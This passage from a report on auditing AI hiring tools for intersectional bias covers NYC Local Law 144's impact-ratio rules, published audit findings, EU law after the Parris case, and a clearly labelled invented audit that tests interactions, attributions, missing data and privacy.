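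A second set of evidence comes from explanations written by language models. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models a decision, such as a rejected job application, and asked them to justify it. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the person's demographic identity, usually signalled by a name. Veldanda compared the explanations within each pair on eight measures, including length, tone, reading level and how often the model hedged.

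Of the 400 pairs, 35 changed more than one attribute. The explanations in these pairs differed by about as much as those in pairs that changed a single attribute, and no measure showed a significant difference between the two kinds of pair. Veldanda warns that 35 pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The design would have trouble detecting an interaction effect even with more pairs. It records the size of each difference but not its direction, and changing any name can alter a few words. Veldanda did not compare two names from the same group, which would have shown how much of the difference is unrelated to identity. If most of it is, pairs that change one attribute and pairs that change two will show similar differences whether or not the attributes interact.

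The signed differences are more informative. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men, a statistically significant difference. For people who differed in several attributes, the average difference was 3.5 words and not significant.

None of this measures the explanations' fidelity to the models' own decisions, because the prompt supplied the decision.

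## Designing a joint audit, and what the law requires

Few laws require the tests described so far. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Auditors there must compare combined groups but don't have to test for interactions. EU law on combined grounds of discrimination doesn't require such tests either.

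### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) allows employers to screen applicants with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For each category of applicant, the auditor divides the share that the tool selects by the share for the most selected category to get the *impact ratio*. If the tool only scores people, the auditor uses the share who score above the median.

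The auditor calculates the ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, there are 23 ratios. This tests for subgroup disparity. The rule sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require margins of error or an additive prediction.

Employers must publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for every category, so readers can calculate an interaction themselves. In the rule's first example, the tool selects 52.2% of white men, 51.2% of white women, 52.0% of Asian men and 45.8% of Asian women. The additive prediction for Asian women is 51.0%, about 5 points above their actual rate. Their impact ratio of 0.877 does not show this gap. The gap's standard error is also about 5 points, so an auditor could not rule out chance.

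An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data, though the employer must still publish the category's size and selection rate. The only ratio below 0.8 in that example is 0.789, for Native American women, and the auditor could omit it because they are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants. The tool selected seven of them, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so there is a case for caution about ratios for groups this small.

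But the exemption depends on a category's share of the data, not on how many people it contains. In the first example, an auditor could exclude a category of 32 people. In the rule's second example, which has 168 applicants, a category of four is too large to exclude. Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted measure has the same flaw.

### What employers have published

*Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software counts as an automated decision tool.

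In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by the combined categories, and none from sex alone.

Gerchick and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 13 audit reports, in which only 4% of ratios were below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because, if each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one ratio that low. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool unless the auditor accounts for the number of comparisons.

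Some audits contain little information about the employer that published them. The rule lets employers pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the pooled data came from that employer. The rule also allows test data when there is too little real data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

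The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The required calculations will probably stay the same for now, since the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes no changes to the rules for bias audits.

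### Combined grounds in EU law

David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The college's scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until January 2011, when Parris was over 60, so he could not have met the condition.

Heterosexual members of any age could have qualified, and so could gay members who turned 60 after the law changed, but older gay members could not. If the effects of age and sexual orientation had been additive, everyone could have qualified, so the exclusion is an interaction effect. Schiek (2017) likewise argues in *Intersektionelle Diskriminierung vor dem Europäischen Gerichtshof* that Parris's disadvantage came only from the interaction of age and orientation.

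Kanubala and Valera call the case a clear example of intersectional discrimination, but the EU Court of Justice found no discrimination. According to the case report *ECJ 24 November 2016, case C-443/15 (Parris), Sex discrimination* (2017), the Court held that the rule did not discriminate by sexual orientation, because EU law left Ireland free to decide when to recognise same-sex partnerships. It also held that the rule did not unlawfully discriminate by age. Finally, it held that the combined effect of two grounds cannot be discrimination if neither ground is discriminatory "taken in isolation".

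Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court in the case, had reached the opposite conclusion on all three points. Schiek asks whether *Parris* was the Court's "DeGraffenreid moment", a reference to *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*.

Under *Parris*, neither a subgroup disparity nor an interaction is enough by itself. Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, gives the example of an employer who won't hire young women because they might take maternity leave. The employer can point to the young men and older women on the staff, so a claim based on age or sex alone would fail. Howard argues that the Court should revisit *Parris*, partly because a newer law recognises such cases.

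The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 7 June 2026, defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on a combination of sex and another protected ground, such as ethnic origin or age. According to the European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women*, this definition allows courts to consider combined grounds in pay cases.

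The definition leaves open whether the two grounds have to interact, and it doesn't require a joint audit. The mandatory pay reports compare women with men, and under Article 3(3) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/970* (2023), employers have no extra duty to gather data on grounds other than sex. A worker could therefore bring a claim about a combined group even if the employer has never measured that group's pay.

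### An invented hiring audit: choosing what to measure

The employer, the tool and all the numbers in this audit are invented. A retailer uses software to decide which job applicants to invite to interview. Its inputs are career breaks, experience, skills and a text score that a language model gives each résumé. The software assessed 3,700 people in a year, of whom 3,300 stated their sex, race and age. To keep the tables short, all 3,300 are white or Black men or women.

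The auditor first has to choose the attributes. Local Law 144 requires only sex and race or ethnicity, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit covered only those attributes. This auditor adds age, divided at 40, the age at which US federal protection against age discrimination begins.

The auditor then chooses invitations to interview as the outcome, because the share of applicants scoring above the median would not show who passes the software's actual cutoff. Nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so the auditor can check demographic parity but not equalized odds.

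Before looking at the results, the auditor also chooses percentage points as the scale and lists 11 tests. Seven compare each combined group with white men under 40, and four test for interactions, one for each pair of attributes and one for all three together.

| | Applicants | Invited | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men under 40 | 800 | 340 | 42.5% | 39% to 46% |
| White men 40 or over | 500 | 196 | 39.2% | 35% to 44% |
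| White women under 40 | 800 | 330 | 41.3% | 38% to 45% |
| White women 40 or over | 560 | 158 | 28.2% | 25% to 32% |
| Black men under 40 | 200 | 80 | 40.0% | 33% to 47% |
| Black men 40 or over | 200 | 77 | 38.5% | 32% to 45% |
| Black women under 40 | 200 | 80 | 40.0% | 33% to 47% |
| Black women 40 or over | 40 | 10 | 25.0% | 14% to 40% |

A single-attribute audit would find no impact ratio below 0.8. The ratio is 0.89 for women and 0.82 for applicants aged 40 or over, and the rates for white and Black applicants are almost equal. The combined table that Local Law 144 requires would also show no ratio below 0.8, since its lowest is 0.87, for white women. Yet the software invites 28% of women aged 40 or over and 42% of men under 40, a ratio of 0.67.

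The 40 Black women aged 40 or over are 1.2% of the data, so a 2% exemption would allow the auditor to leave out their ratio. It is better to report their rate with its interval, so readers can see that the software may treat this group very badly and that 40 people are too few to be sure.

### The same audit: testing for an interaction

Combining white and Black applicants gives four larger groups:

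| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% of 1,000 | 39% of 700 |
| Women | 41% of 1,000 | 28% of 600 |

The additive prediction for older women is 41 + 39 − 42 = 38%, so the interaction is −10 points, with a 95% interval from −17 to −3. Adding the effects in log-odds or multiplying the ratios also predicts 38%, so the finding doesn't depend on the scale. The proportion of Black applicants differs between the four groups, but this doesn't explain the interaction. Estimating it separately for each race and averaging the two estimates, weighted by precision, still gives about −10 points.

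The auditor then has to correct for running 11 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, testing at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false finding 43% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 11 and accept only *p*-values below 0.0045. Two results meet this threshold: the 14-point gap between older white women and younger white men, and the interaction between sex and age, with a *p*-value of 0.003. With hundreds of combinations, the max-*z* rule in ADDIS would be better.

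The gap for older Black women is larger, at 17.5 points, but its *p*-value of 0.013 misses the significance threshold. The auditor should report the gap as unresolved and collect more data, because a non-significant result from 40 people is no evidence of equal treatment. The three-way interaction, which would show whether race changes the penalty for older women, could be anywhere from −23 to +16 points.

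Older women account for most of the gap between women and men, and most of the gap between older and younger applicants. Younger women are only 1 point behind younger men, and older men are only 3 points behind them. Separate audits of sex and age would have found statistically significant gaps of 4.6 points for women and 7.6 points for older applicants. The retailer might then have treated these as two problems, one affecting all women and the other affecting everyone aged 40 or over.

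### The same audit: finding the cause

The rates don't show whether the software reacts to signs of sex and age or to something else in older women's applications. To find out, the auditor takes 2,000 real résumés and makes four versions of each, one for each combination of a man's or woman's name and recent or older graduation dates. The auditor chooses to hold everything else constant, including career breaks.

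| Share invited | Recent dates | Older dates |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 40% | 39% |
| Woman's name | 40% | 37% |

The interaction is −2 points, with an interval from −3 to −1. The software therefore reacts to the combination of a woman's name and older dates, but this explains only a small part of the 10-point interaction among real applicants. A test that changed only the names on résumés with recent dates would have found nothing.

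The auditor next uses the joint contrast of attributions to divide the 10 points among the software's inputs. The baseline is a fixed set of comparison applicants, 45% of whom the software would invite.

| Average attribution, in points | Men under 40 | Men 40 or over | Women under 40 | Women 40 or over | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career breaks | −1 | −2 | −3 | −11 | −7 |
| Text score | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
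| Experience and skills | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | −3 | −6 | −4 | −17 | −10 |

Career breaks appear to account for 7 of the 10 points. An explanation of the sex gap alone would also have identified career breaks, which account for almost all of that 4.6-point gap. But it would have suggested that women in general lose out because of them, even though younger women lose only 2 points more than younger men.

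Before relying on this explanation, the auditor checks that it is accurate for each combined group. If the attributions are right, deleting every career break and rerunning the software should raise the four rates by 1, 2, 3 and 11 points. The first three rise as expected, but the rate for older women rises by only 9 points, because some of them would still miss out because of their text scores. The interaction shrinks from minus 10 to minus 5 points, so removing career breaks would eliminate half of it, not the 70% predicted from the attributions.

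Checking the explanation one attribute at a time would have made this error look smaller. The error averages 0.8 points for women and 0.9 for applicants aged 40 or over, compared with 2 points for older women.

The retailer now has to decide whether career breaks help predict job performance. If they don't, it can remove them as an input and retrain the software, but the auditor would have to repeat the whole audit because the new version might rely more on other proxies.

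### Missing demographic data

The invented audit left out 400 people who did not state their sex, race or age. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits also lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. Local Law 144's rules require the auditor to report how many people have missing data, but not how the tool treated them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* people are missing data. If all the missing people belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between these limits:

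*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

On this basis, 70% of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed the number of missing people could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

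For older women in the invented audit, the formula gives a range of 17% to 57%, which is too wide to be useful. But the retailer knows what its software did with all 400 people, and the auditor can use this to narrow the range. Suppose the software invited 150 of them and rejected 250. For the rate for older women to reach the additive prediction of 38%, at least 97 of the 150 invited would have to be older women, and none of the 250 rejected could be. Older women make up only 13% of the invited applicants whose details are known, so missing data is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

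When sex and race data are missing, some auditors might guess sex from first names and race from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which hides interactions more than marginal gaps. For example, if the four groups are equal in size and each attribute is guessed wrong at random in 10% of cases, a measured marginal gap shrinks to 80% of its true size. A measured interaction shrinks to 64% (80% of 80%) because it depends on both guesses.

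### The privacy cost

Asking people directly gives better data, but applicants may reasonably fear that an employer will use their answers against them. The risk grows with each attribute added, and a file that records race, religion, disability and sexual orientation could do serious harm if it leaked. EU data protection law requires special justification for collecting any of these attributes. As a precaution, an independent auditor can hold the answers so that recruiters never see them.

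Publishing the results can also expose people. If a table shows that a tool rejected all six members of a combined group, anyone who knows that a particular member applied can tell that the tool rejected that person. Leaving small groups out of the table may not prevent this. In the New York rule's first example, the race table shows that the tool selected 18 of 41 Native American applicants, and the combined table shows that it selected 11 of 24 Native American men. Even if the auditor removes the row for Native American women, a reader can subtract to find that the tool selected 7 of 17.

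To prevent this, the auditor would have to merge categories, round the counts or hide a second group, all of which make small combined groups harder to examine. The auditor could instead give the full table to a regulator and publish a less detailed one, which would protect applicants without hiding the worst-treated groups from everyone.
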